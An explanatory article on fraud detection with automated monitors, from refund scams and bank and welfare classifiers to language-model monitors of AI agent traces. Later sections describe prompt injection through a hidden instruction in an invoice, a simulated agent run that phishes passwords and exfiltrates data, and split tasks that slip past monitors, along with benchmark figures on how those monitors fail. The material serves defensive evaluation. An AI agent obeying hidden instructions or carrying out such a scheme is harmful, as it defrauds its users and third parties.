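# Using AI monitors to detect and verify fraud and loophole exploitation in automated systems

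## What does it mean to use one AI system to watch for abuse of another?

Banks, online shops, welfare agencies and AI companies do much of their business through automated systems, meaning software that accepts requests and acts on them without a person approving each one. Some people exploit these systems for gain, increasingly with AI. According to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, the UK's national fraud reporting agency recorded a 370% increase in reports that identify AI as enabling the fraud. Part of that rise may come from people looking for AI more than they used to. One response is to add a monitor, a second system that reads the automated system's activity and rates how suspicious it is. The monitor is now often an AI model itself.

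### A refund scheme from start to finish

The following case is invented, but most of its parts are real. A fruit shop in China sells through a large online platform. When a buyer complains of spoiled fruit and attaches a photo, the platform's software refunds small sums at once and the buyer keeps the fruit. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers about such "refund-only" claims for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*. One platform worker put the limit for more or less automatic approval at 20 yuan, about three US dollars.

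An offender uses an AI agent to defraud this shop. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as email, a browser or a payment interface. The offender's agent orders small boxes of fruit through several dozen accounts and files a claim on each order, with an AI-generated picture of mould.

The platform keeps a record of every claim: the account, time, amount, delivery address, message and photo. The monitor reads these records and gives each claim a suspicion score, say from 1 to 10. The platform has set the alert threshold at 7. A single claim in this scheme scores 3, because fruit does go mouldy and the sum is tiny. In the second week, the monitor has enough records to compare accounts. It finds that eleven accounts share two delivery addresses and that the same patch of mould appears in photos from different orders. The group's score rises to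 8, and the monitor sends an alert to an investigator.

The investigator asks the buyers for a video, or for the fruit back. Some don't answer, and others say they have thrown it away. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that they often hear this, and American shops hear it too. Modern Retail (2026) describes a customer who, when asked for a video of the damage, replied that there was glass in the box and it had gone in the bin. Such replies prove little, since honest buyers throw away mouldy fruit too. So the investigator checks the payment records, finds that all the accounts draw on one wallet, and reaches a verdict of fraud. The platform then refuses the open claims, closes the accounts and reports the offender to the police. Engineers add the case to the examples the monitor learns from. The verdict now serves as ground truth, the correct answer that people use to train or score a monitor.

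A court in Hunan province ruled on a very similar case in 2026, though a man ran the scheme without an AI agent. 央视新闻's *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, describes how he used AI photo-editing software to add rot to pictures of durians and cherries to claim refunds. He placed more than 100 orders in four months and kept fruit worth over 16,000 yuan. A platform went to the police, who traced him through network addresses and found 75 phones in his home. The court sentenced him to a year in prison. The phones suggest how much manual work the scheme took, work that an AI agent would save.

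Other institutions follow much the same steps but divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes how the maker of the AI model Claude handles misuse, lists the steps as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Attribution, which means working out who was behind the activity, is done only "where the evidence allows". In the design that the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England tested in Project Hertha, a payment system's monitor flags an account, but the customer's own bank decides whether to investigate and later reports the outcome back. BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* shows why these reports are useful. In simulated data, a payment-system model trained on labelled past cases found 39% of the illicit accounts, while one that looked only for unusual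 patterns found 6%.

Banks monitored transactions for fraud before they used AI, with written rules such as an alert for any withdrawal above a set sum. In the 1990s card issuers added neural networks, programs that learn from past transactions which combinations of amount, place and time tend to go with fraud. The best known was HNC Software's Falcon, launched in 1992. Later machine-learning methods handled more data but still worked mostly on numbers and categories. Language models made it possible to monitor ordinary text too. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, take a written policy and a message and label the message "safe" or "unsafe". The newest monitors read a whole trace, the ordered record of an AI agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. They can therefore look for split tasks, in which an offender divides a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. *Towards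 a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations, including guard models and whole-trace readers, on some 6,200 traces.

### What there is to catch

The refund scheme is fraud, which means gain obtained by deceiving a person or a system in breach of a rule. English law recognizes fraud against a system, even though software has no beliefs. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss, and the representation counts if the person submits it to a device "with or without human intervention". A fake photo that only a refund program reads would qualify.

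Loophole exploitation means gaining, without lying, from acts that a system's written rules allow but its designers did not intend. A merchant told Zhang and colleagues about buyers who bundle goods to reach a discount, then return most of the order and keep the rest at the reduced price. The purchases are real, and the rules allow the returns. The press uses the word "loophole" more loosely. Palat's *Teen jailed for 11,900-order cosmetics refund scam worth $570,000* uses it for a gap that a Chinese teenager found in a shop's refund form, which let customers type in their own courier tracking numbers. The teenager claimed refunds without sending the goods back, and a Shanghai court imposed six years in prison. The gap in the form was a loophole, but the claims made through it were false. The line between exploiting a loophole and making false claims is harder to draw than this case suggests.

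When someone misuses an AI service, the victim often has no connection to the service. Pramod and colleagues describe a simulated run in which a user has an AI agent write and send a phishing email, collect the passwords that come back, log in with them and email the stolen data to the attacker. The user has not cheated the AI company, which may well have received its fee, but has used a working system for the wrong purpose.

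These categories overlap. The refund scheme is fraud against the shop and, from the AI company's perspective, misuse of its model. In a hypothetical case from RUSI's commentary, the user of the AI is the victim. A small business lets an AI agent pay its routine invoices, and a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details. This is prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows an instruction hidden in material it reads. A monitor that looks for bad intent in the user's requests would find none, because the fraudster wrote the malicious instruction.

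### Where a monitor can sit

The AI company whose model the offender uses has the most revealing record, the trace. If the offender in the fruit case wrote "make the mould look real" to the agent, the trace includes that sentence. But the company does not know whether the fruit was rotten or whether the shop paid. It also loses track of an offender who spreads the work over several AI services, and it has no record of one who runs a downloadable model on private hardware. Anthropic says it learns of misuse from intelligence partners and open sources as well as its own detection tools, which is sensible given these gaps.

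The system under attack has the claims, the photos and the account histories, but not the instructions behind them. A single shop can learn less from this evidence than the platform can, because it knows only what a buyer has done in that shop. Zhang and colleagues found that platform staff may have the buyer's identity, full purchase history and risk profile. One merchant in their study discovered that a buyer had used the same manipulated photo to claim compensation from four shops at once, each of which had received only one plausible complaint. Some merchants now post suspicious photos in group chats to find such repeats, which the platform could look for in its own data.

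A third place for a monitor is a body that sees many firms, such as a payment network or a regulator. It can follow money across institutions but usually has little information about any one transaction. Project Hertha measured this trade-off by building an artificial economy of 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions, spread over eight banks, with 2,000 hidden money-laundering schemes. The banks had full data on their own customers, while the payment system had the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver.

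When every monitor flagged the same number of accounts, the banks alone found 44% of the illicit ones, the payment system alone found 39%, and banks that also used the payment system's scores found 49%. The gain was larger for kinds of scheme absent from the training data, from 33% to 41%. The payment system's wider view helped most when a scheme ran through many accounts at different banks. The schemes were based on experts' descriptions rather than real cases, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The ranking is plausible, since for most schemes knowing the customer well helps more than having a less detailed view of the whole network, and having both helps most.

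Having both requires sharing data, and the obstacles to that are often legal. Ten of the 29 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought privacy rules hindered the creation of a fraud database across platforms. In the fruit case, the AI company has the instruction, the platform has the photo, and the payment network has the wallet. Currently, nobody is likely to compare the three unless the police ask for them.

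### How to measure a monitor

Suppose that the platform takes 1,000 refund claims whose true nature it has established, 50 of them malicious, and runs its monitor over them.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent claims | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious cases that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are malicious, 40 of 59, or about 68%. Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is 97%, only slightly higher than the 95% that a monitor would score if it never raised an alert.

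The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a monitor flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are wrong, and the literature sometimes uses the same term for both. The BIS Innovation Hub, for example, cites reports that many banks' alert systems have "false positive rates" as high as 95%, meaning that 95 of every 100 alerts are mistaken, a precision of 5%. When fraud is rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can easily have a precision that low.

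F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table, this gives 2 × 0.68 × 0.80 / (0.68 + 0.80), or about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a monitor cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Pramod and colleagues decline to use F1 because it changes with the base rate, the share of all activity that is malicious, even when the monitor has not changed. They instead report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, reasoning that whoever runs the monitor can handle only so many false alarms.

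All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 7 to 5 raises both recall and the number of false alerts. AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious claim scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The 50 malicious and 950 innocent claims make 47,500 such pairs, and AUC is the share that the monitor ranks correctly, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC can't be calculated from the table alone, because the table records only which side of the threshold each claim fell on.

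None of these measures accounts for when an alert is raised. In the phishing run, the agent commits to sending the email at message 25 and sends off the stolen data at message 68. An alert at message 71 would count towards recall like any other, even though it would come too late to protect anyone's password.

### Detection and verification

The table depends on someone already knowing which claims were malicious. Outside a test, a monitor produces only a score, which is a reason to investigate. Verification follows an alert and establishes what was done, who did it and with what intent. Platform workers told Zhang and colleagues that they treat automated screening as a first filter and check its flags by hand before contacting a customer.

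Detecting fraud can be much easier than proving it. 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for China's *Workers' Daily*, describes a clothing shop owner who agreed to a refund if the buyer cut up the garment. The buyer's photo showed oddly regular cuts, and a bow and part of the pattern were missing. An AI tool indicated that the picture might be a composite. When the owner listed the faults, the buyer dropped the claim, then filed it again the next day, and the platform paid. The owner and the tool had probably both detected a fake, but the owner had nothing that the platform would accept as proof. A lawyer quoted in the report says it is easy to send an AI picture but hard to prove that it is one, partly because platforms compress uploaded images and may strip out the original data.

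Acting on a score without verification can also harm other people. Before the police found the man with the 75 phones, several platforms had marked his entire county as high-risk. Sellers stopped shipping durians and cherries there, and 央视新闻 quotes a police officer as saying that residents could not buy them online. The platforms were right that something was wrong in the county, but they did not yet know who was responsible.

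Platforms can't investigate every claim, so they have to choose which ones to investigate. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom 肖 also interviewed, proposes that software handle ordinary small claims while people review large orders, new accounts and buyers who often ask for refunds. This is reasonable, and it would probably have stopped the durian scheme sooner. But the hypothetical AI agent makes small claims and can spread them over enough old accounts that no single buyer asks for refunds often. No person would review any of its claims unless the monitor added them up across accounts.

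## How do monitors score payments, accounts and claims?

Most monitors in banks and welfare agencies work on structured records, which are tables with a row for each payment, account or claim and a column for each fact about it, such as the amount or date. The methods differ mainly in whether they compare a row with past frauds, the customer's own habits, or the accounts around it. Large institutions usually combine several methods.

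### Learning from past cases

A supervised classifier learns from past payments that its builders have marked as fraudulent or honest. The builders turn each payment into a list of numbers called features. Some features, like the amount, come straight from the record, while others are computed, such as the number of payments the customer made in the past hour. A fitting program then finds the weights that make the known labels most probable, and the classifier uses those weights to give any new payment a probability of fraud.

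Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a bank uses such a model with four features. A customer who usually pays about £100 at a time sends £800 to a new payee from their usual phone. The weights in this example are invented.

| Feature | Weight | This payment | Contribution |
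|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −7.0 |
| Payee is new | 1.5 | yes | +1.5 |
| Amount, in doublings of the customer's usual payment | 0.8 | 3 | +2.4 |
| Device is new | 1.2 | no | 0 |
| Payee shares a device or address with a known fraudulent account | 3.0 | no | 0 |
| Sum (z) | | | −3.1 |

The probability of fraud is 1 / (1 + e^3.1), or about 4.3%. A payment of the usual size to a familiar payee has a z of −7 and a probability of about 0.09%. The £800 payment is nearly 50 times as likely to be fraudulent as the ordinary one, but it is still very probably legitimate. If the bank's threshold is 10%, the payment goes through. The same payment from a new phone would score 13% and raise an alert.

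In this model the contributions add up, so a new payee counts the same whether the customer opened the account yesterday or ten years ago. Many institutions prefer boosted trees, which can take into account combinations such as a new payee on a new account. A boosted-tree model is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Project Hertha used XGBoost, a popular program of this kind. These methods are old by the standards of AI, but they work well on tabular data, and in one trading simulation a simple trained classifier beat language models.

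A classifier is best at catching schemes that resemble those in its training data. The BIS Innovation Hub trained its models on the first nine months of a simulated year, with labels for seven of the ten money-laundering patterns, and tested them on the last three months. The banks' classifier found 52% of the illicit accounts in the seven known patterns and 33% in the three new ones.

The second figure is better than one might expect, but the "new" patterns were not entirely new. One involved recently opened accounts that suddenly changed their behaviour and dealt heavily with risky countries, and all of these signs also belonged to a pattern in the training data. A real offender with an original idea would probably be harder for the classifier to catch than these simulated ones were.

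Fraud that nobody recognized at the time is a worse problem, because those payments are recorded as honest and the classifier learns to let similar ones through. Labels can also arrive months late, after offenders have changed their methods.

### A classifier at work in a welfare agency

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a supervised classifier to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model picked the case. Some low-risk requests go into the same queue. This is a good design because staff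 who knew the score might just agree with it.

Staff judged the high-risk requests fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a control sample of high-risk and other requests. DWP says that it mixes the two kinds "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it draws the same fraction of each, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if the sample were half and half with no reweighting. The model's precision can't be calculated from the ratio alone. It would be 5.8% if 2% of the control requests were fraudulent, and 58% if 20% were.

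The model's direct savings have been modest, at under £5 million over three years from about 7,000 rejected requests, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official. DWP estimates that all fraud on advances cost between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, and it credits its controls as a whole for the improvement. However, these ranges overlap, and Schofield concedes that the department does not run random checks to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests.

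People reviewing existing claims have saved far more than the model. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, about 6,000 staff were checking Universal Credit claims by March 2025. They had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million. The model is clearly a small part of DWP's defences, although the comparison somewhat favours the reviewers, who also correct honest errors, cover a much larger pot of money and must cost much more.

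DWP also checked whether the model treats groups differently. The model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were right only 58% as often. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests can resemble those of an innocent group. That might explain why the model flags a group more often, but if the group's requests really included that much more fraud, the flags should not be right less often. DWP concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some ages and said it would retrain it.

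The model flagged people who are not UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, though its flags were right about as often for both groups. A model can therefore be equally precise for two groups and still raise many more false alarms for one of them. The delays here were fairly short, with a median of one day when staff approved a flagged request.

In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how the results differed between groups. DWP answered that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures for the advances model (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The answer may only mean that DWP doesn't count a check before an advance as a fraud investigation.

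### Looking for the unusual

Anomaly detection doesn't need labels. It measures how far a payment or account lies from normal behaviour, either the customer's own or that of similar customers. If a customer's payments average £100 with a standard deviation of £40, an £800 payment lies 17.5 standard deviations above the average. For accounts with many features, Project Hertha used a method called Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random points. Unusual accounts are separated from the rest after fewer splits than ordinary accounts, which have many close neighbours.

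The approach suits hijacked accounts, where a thief's behaviour suddenly replaces the owner's. It can also find schemes nobody has seen before. But honest customers' payments also look odd when they buy a car, move house or get married. An offender can also stay within normal limits, as in the fruit-refund scheme, where a claim for a few yuan on a mouldy box looks ordinary.

In Project Hertha, anomaly detection did worse than the supervised model even on new patterns, where it should have had its best chance of doing better. With the payment system's data, anomaly detection found 5% of the illicit accounts in those patterns, while the supervised model found 31%. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts that anomaly detection flagged were innocent.

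The overlap between old and new patterns must have helped the supervised model. Each monitor flagged only the riskiest 1% of accounts. Anomaly detection caught about five times as many illicit accounts as a random 1% would have included, so it has some use where no labels exist. The BIS Innovation Hub suggests starting with anomaly detection and building up labels from the investigations that follow.

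### Following the links

Graph methods treat accounts as points and draw a line between any two that share a device or an address, or that pay each other. Suppose the payee of the £800 has used the same phone as an account the bank closed for fraud last month. The payment itself is the same, but the fourth feature in the table now adds 3.0. This raises the sum from −3.1 to −0.1 and the probability of fraud from 4.3% to 47.5%, well above the threshold. The link multiplies the odds of fraud by e^3, or about 20.

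More elaborate methods look at the pattern of payments between accounts. In a fan-in, many accounts pay into one. In a scatter-gather scheme, one account pays many others, which all pass the money to the same final account. In a cycle, the money returns to the account it started from. Graph neural networks go further by repeatedly combining each account's features with those of its neighbours, so an account three steps away from a known fraudster's can score higher than one with no connection to it.

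Graph methods are well suited to catching an offender who keeps every claim small. Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026) describes a US scheme in which 100 applicants filed 450 applications in 24 states and obtained $2.6 million in pandemic loans. That averages less than $6,000 per application, which would hardly stand out. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, the watchdog that identified the scheme, says there are tens of thousands of cases like it.

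The committee has since trained an AI-based "fraud prevention engine" on more than five million pandemic applications. Its director told Congress that the engine would have flagged at least tens of billions of dollars in fraudulent claims if it had existed when the pandemic began. That claim relies partly on hindsight, because the engine learned from the programmes it would have protected, and nobody had those examples in the spring of 2020. The engine may do well against the next wave of similar fraud, depending on the data. At the same hearing, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US government's auditor, warned that searching for fraud with flawed data would give poor results. The GAO has made the same point in writing, adding that a system that produces errors will erode trust in the use of AI to detect fraud.

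Checking links between accounts misses some fraud. An offender with one clean account has no links, and money can't be traced once it leaves the records, for instance as cash. Project Hertha's payment system also did much worse on schemes that involved few accounts and several payment methods. Links can also cast suspicion on innocent people, because families share devices and students share houses. If one of four flatmates commits fraud, the other three get the same extra 3.0 in the table above, unless the model has further features that tell them apart.

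A bank can also use a network score from the payment system. Project Hertha compared ways of doing this by average precision, which averages a monitor's precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on one threshold. A bank that relied on the payment system's score alone did 10% worse than with its own model. Taking the higher of the two scores gave a 6% improvement. Feeding the payment system's score into the bank's own model as another feature, like the fourth row of the table, worked best, with a 12% improvement. The bank's model could then learn from past investigations which kinds of case the outside score works well for.

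These averages cover a wide range, from an average precision of about 1% on the hardest pattern to around 90% on the easiest. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall improvement material but small, which seems right.

The payment system's model was also much more reliable for the accounts it ranked as riskiest. When it flagged only the top 500, 95% of them were illicit. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of all illicit ones, 73% of the flags were wrong. An operator could reasonably act fast on the top 500 and send the other flagged accounts to investigators, though real accounts may be harder to separate than simulated ones.

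### Reading whole payment histories

All of these methods rely on features that people designed. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can instead learn which patterns matter from a long sequence of raw payments. For example, a £1 test payment, a change of device and a large transfer may each look harmless, but in that order and within an hour they suggest a stolen account. Developers often train such models first on unlabelled histories, by hiding some entries and having the model predict them, and only then use the scarce fraud labels.

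Project Hertha tested one such model, UniTTab, against XGBoost:

| Average precision | XGBoost | UniTTab |
|---|---|---|
| Bank data, known patterns | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Bank data, new patterns | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Payment-system data, known patterns | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Payment-system data, new patterns | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The transformer did clearly better on new patterns, especially with the payment system's more limited data. It did slightly worse on known patterns with full bank data, perhaps because the bank's ready-made features already capture most of the useful information about familiar fraud. Its scores on new patterns were still low, so a bank using such a model would miss many new schemes or have to accept many false alerts.

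A model that learns from histories also has little data on a new account, and an offender can build up an innocent history on an account before misusing it. The model's scores are harder to explain, too. With the logistic model, an investigator can read the reasons for an alert directly from the table. For a transformer, the BIS Innovation Hub suggests training a second model to estimate which inputs mattered. The estimate gives the investigator a starting point, but it can be wrong.

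### What governments and banks report

The US Treasury has used machine learning against cheque fraud since late 2022. Its *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* credits the new process with $375 million in recoveries in its first year. The Hill's *Treasury Department uses AI to recover $1 billion in fraud* puts the fiscal 2024 figure at about $1 billion. A Treasury official told Congress that over $1.9 billion was prevented and recovered in fiscal 2024 and 2025 together (Miskell (2026), in *Statement of Renata Miskell*).

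If these figures are comparable, the total for fiscal 2025 was roughly $0.9 billion, so growth had stopped. The monitor may have reached its limit, or there may have been less fraud left to catch. There is no control group and no count of the legitimate cheques that the process delayed, so these totals are weaker evidence than DWP's ratio, even though the sums are hundreds of times larger.

Most of the Treasury's reported success comes from simpler tools. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *New Do Not Pay Dataset Strengthens Program Ability to Prevent Improper Payments* reports a total of $11.7 billion in potential fraud and improper payments for fiscal 2025, more than ten times the cheque figure. Much of this work is data matching, which compares a record with an authoritative list without machine learning. Miskell says that one system found about $1.3 billion in improper payments by looking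 for people who drew benefits in more than one state.

Newsroom America's *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2026 the Treasury checked 1.1 billion payments against death records and returned about 13,500 of them (one in 81,000), worth $175 million. There is little reason to use a model to estimate something that can be looked up in a good list.

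Matching works less well when the list records something slightly different from what the agency needs to know. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC, the British tax authority, tried to find Child Benefit recipients who had moved abroad by using airline data to identify people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. In a 2024 pilot, staff first checked whether the person still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped that check in the full rollout of August 2025 because it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff it had hired.

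HMRC then opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended the payments. The people it wrongly suspected included residents of Northern Ireland who had flown out and come home by land through Ireland, so the data showed their departure but not their return. The auditor estimates that 38% of the cases HMRC investigated were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the auditor agrees that the two stages are hard to compare.

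The missing check probably caused much of the damage. In terms of the logistic model, a current British job is a feature with a large negative weight, and HMRC set that weight to zero when it dropped the check. HMRC has since restored the check and now gives people a month to reply before stopping their payments.

Banks rarely publish how well their monitors perform. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) cites British industry figures for scams that trick customers into sending money themselves. In 2024, after banks had invested in real-time detection, cases fell by 20% and losses by 2%, to just over £450 million. But nobody knows what would have happened without the investment. The figures imply that the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth, perhaps because the monitors mostly stopped small scams or because scammers went after larger sums.

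Jagtiani and colleagues also warn against adding more models that all learned from the same data. Their example is Zillow, an American property company that bought houses at prices set by machine-learning models. Its models for valuing, bidding and reselling had all learned from years of rising prices, so they all went wrong when the market slowed in 2021, and the company lost $881 million that year. If a bank's payment, voice and anomaly monitors have also learned from the same data, they will miss the same new fraud. The proposed remedy is to delay a payment and ask a person when the models disagree. House prices are only an analogy, but Project Hertha also suggests that different data is useful, because that is probably why the payment system's score helped the banks.

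### When the customer is an AI agent

Fraud monitors also use signals such as a customer's typing rhythm, mouse movements, device and time taken to fill in a form. For years these signals helped to separate people from bots, and account owners from thieves. They work badly when an honest customer sends an AI agent to shop, because the agent can resemble a criminal's program. It may run on a rented server, fill in a form instantly and place the order at three in the morning.

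In the logistic model, if the customer's own agent makes the £800 payment from a server that the bank has never seen, the payment scores 13% and raises a false alert. As more customers use agents, more honest payments come from new devices, and the weight on the new-device feature shrinks when the bank retrains its model. If that weight falls to zero, the false alert goes away, but a payment by a thief who logs in from a strange device with a stolen password also scores 4.3% instead of 13%, and the bank lets it through.

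The evidence that this is already happening comes mostly from companies that sell protection against it. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, written by an executive of one such company, Arkose Labs, says the company's research found "identical technical characteristics" in honest and malicious agents, but the article gives no data. It also says ordinary language models can solve at least 80% of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

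The article's claim that the agents are identical is probably too strong, since it also recommends several ways to tell them apart. Some of these, such as checking for a virtual machine, would flag many honest agents. Others look more promising because they depend on what many agents do together, such as a hundred accounts taking the same action at the same moment, or many attempts that mostly fail. These are closer to graph and anomaly methods than to the old test of whether a human is typing.

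Another proposal in the article is to have agents register and to tie each one to a verified customer. This would help honest agents get through but would do less to expose malicious ones, which can use the ordinary web pages without identifying themselves, as many honest tools do today.

Registration would not help the small business whose agent reads an invoice with a hidden instruction to use new bank details. The agent is genuine, the device is familiar and the amount is normal, so only the new payee counts against the payment in the logistic model, which scores it at 0.4%. A link between the payee's account and a known fraudster would raise the score to only 7.6%, still below the threshold. The best evidence of the fraud is the text of the invoice, which has no column in the table.

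## How well can a language model judge what an AI agent is doing?

A language model can read the invoice. In the trace of the small business's agent, it can find the owner's request for a routine payment, the hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the payment that followed.

An engineer can turn a language model into a monitor by writing a prompt that contains part of the trace and asks for a suspicion score. Pramod and colleagues ask for two or three sentences of reasoning, then a number from 1 to 10. They usually run the monitor five times on the same text and average the scores, because its answers vary.

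### What the monitor reads and judges

The engineer first decides how much of the trace the monitor sees. Showing it only the agent's latest message takes little compute, but a harmful task split across several messages can look harmless one message at a time. In the simulated phishing run, the user asks the agent to look up a company's staff portal, draft an email from the IT department and open an email account. Each request could be ordinary office work, but the plan is much easier to recognise from the whole conversation.

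The engineer also decides how often the monitor gives a score. It can score every message, only the agent's messages, or the finished trace. A score on the finished trace can help an investigator, but it comes too late to block the agent's actions. Agents often announce a step before they call the tool, and a monitor that scores the announcement leaves time to block the call.

Finally, a monitor can be prompted to judge content, for example how malicious the tasks in the conversation are as a whole, or to judge the agent's current action. The two questions sound alike and give similar results on split tasks, but they give completely different results on prompt injection.

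Early work on split tasks focused on the content of requests. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed "lightweight sequential monitors", which read the user's requests so far, estimate after each one how likely it is that the user has a harmful goal, and halt the work once the estimate passes a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues' summary, a small model with a good prompt did better than expensive reasoning models. Mixing unrelated harmless requests into the sequence made the harmful goal harder to recognise. However, Chen's test gave full credit for flagging the first request, so it did not penalise a monitor for raising the alarm before there was much reason to.

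### A test on split tasks and hidden instructions

The Oxford benchmark starts from Chen's 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks of the same form. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, generated the agent's messages and simulated the result of every tool call. A second set of 582 traces mixes harmless requests into the harmful tasks.

To create prompt injection traces, Pramod and colleagues took recorded runs in which an agent reads a hidden instruction and had Gemma write what happened next. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of these traces. In the other 947, which count as benign, it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. The remaining 1,644 traces end with the agent refusing a harmful request.

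Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of the benign traces. That would mean far too many false alerts on most real services, but a stricter limit would have ruled out most of the monitors. When Pramod and colleagues tried 2%, their three main monitors had a usable threshold in only one of six tests. The monitors gave too many benign traces the highest score, and no threshold can separate those from harmful traces with the same score.

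The benchmark also measures when the monitor raises its first flag. The "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes with the tool call that completes the user's or attacker's goal. In the phishing run, the window lasts from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14, where the agent only drafts the email, is too early. The median window is ten messages long for split tasks and two for prompt injection.

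These results are for four monitors that all run on Gemma 4. "In window" is the share of harmful traces in which the first flag fell inside the harm window.

| Monitor sees / judges | Split tasks: AUC | Recall | In window | Injection: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message / action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation / content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none | none |
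| Whole conversation / action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Selected quotes / agent's behaviour | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The last monitor calls the model twice. The first call picks out suspicious quotes from the conversation, and the second scores those quotes without access to the rest of the conversation.

The content monitor was the best of the four at recognising split tasks but barely better than chance at detecting prompt injection. It had no usable threshold for prompt injection because it gave 63% of the benign traces a score of 10. This happened because the benign traces also contain the hidden instruction, and a monitor that judges the words will flag it whether or not the agent obeys. In the invoice case, this monitor would give the same score to an agent that paid the fraudster and one that paid the real supplier instead.

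The 0.52 slightly understates the content monitor's usefulness, because the test only counts attacks that work. A business would probably want to know about invoices that contain attacks even if its agent ignores them. But it would not want to stop the agent every time, and the content monitor can't identify when the agent should be stopped.

The monitor that judged actions lost less than 0.01 of AUC on split tasks and was nearly perfect on injection. The other models that Pramod and colleagues used as monitors showed the same pattern. Model size mattered much more for injection than for split tasks. The smallest of four Qwen3.5 versions still reached an AUC of 0.90 on split tasks when it judged actions, but it flagged only 26% of the injections inside the window, while the largest flagged 94%.

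Reading the whole conversation also helped. On split tasks, the content monitor's AUC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the single-message monitor's with all nine models that ran both. Asking for long step-by-step reasoning was less useful. It made the monitor's answers 38 to 113 times as long, and it raised AUC slightly with Gemma but lowered it slightly with Qwen3.6.

### Guards that check each step

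Developers train guard models specifically for monitoring, but many judge text against a fixed list of harmful content, which limits what they can find. In the Oxford benchmark, Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on split tasks and 0.80 on injection, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had 0.90 and 0.63. At the 10% limit, Llama Guard caught about half of the injections and Qwen3Guard about a quarter. Pramod and colleagues replaced Llama Guard's list with their own policy, which helped slightly on split tasks and not at all on injection. They point out that the guards have no category for an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave.

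Newer guards judge what an agent does. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) cites one trained to assess an agent's whole trace. *StepGuard* (2026) presents another, which inspects every tool call before it runs, lets safe calls through and replaces unsafe ones with a message telling the agent to reconsider. The most common cause of its misses was failure to recognise malicious intent (20%). Misunderstood tools, missed limits on the agent's authority, and risks that built up over several steps each accounted for 17.5%. Most of these mistakes are about how one step relates to others. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) makes the same point about guards in general, that individually plausible actions can add up to an unsafe result.

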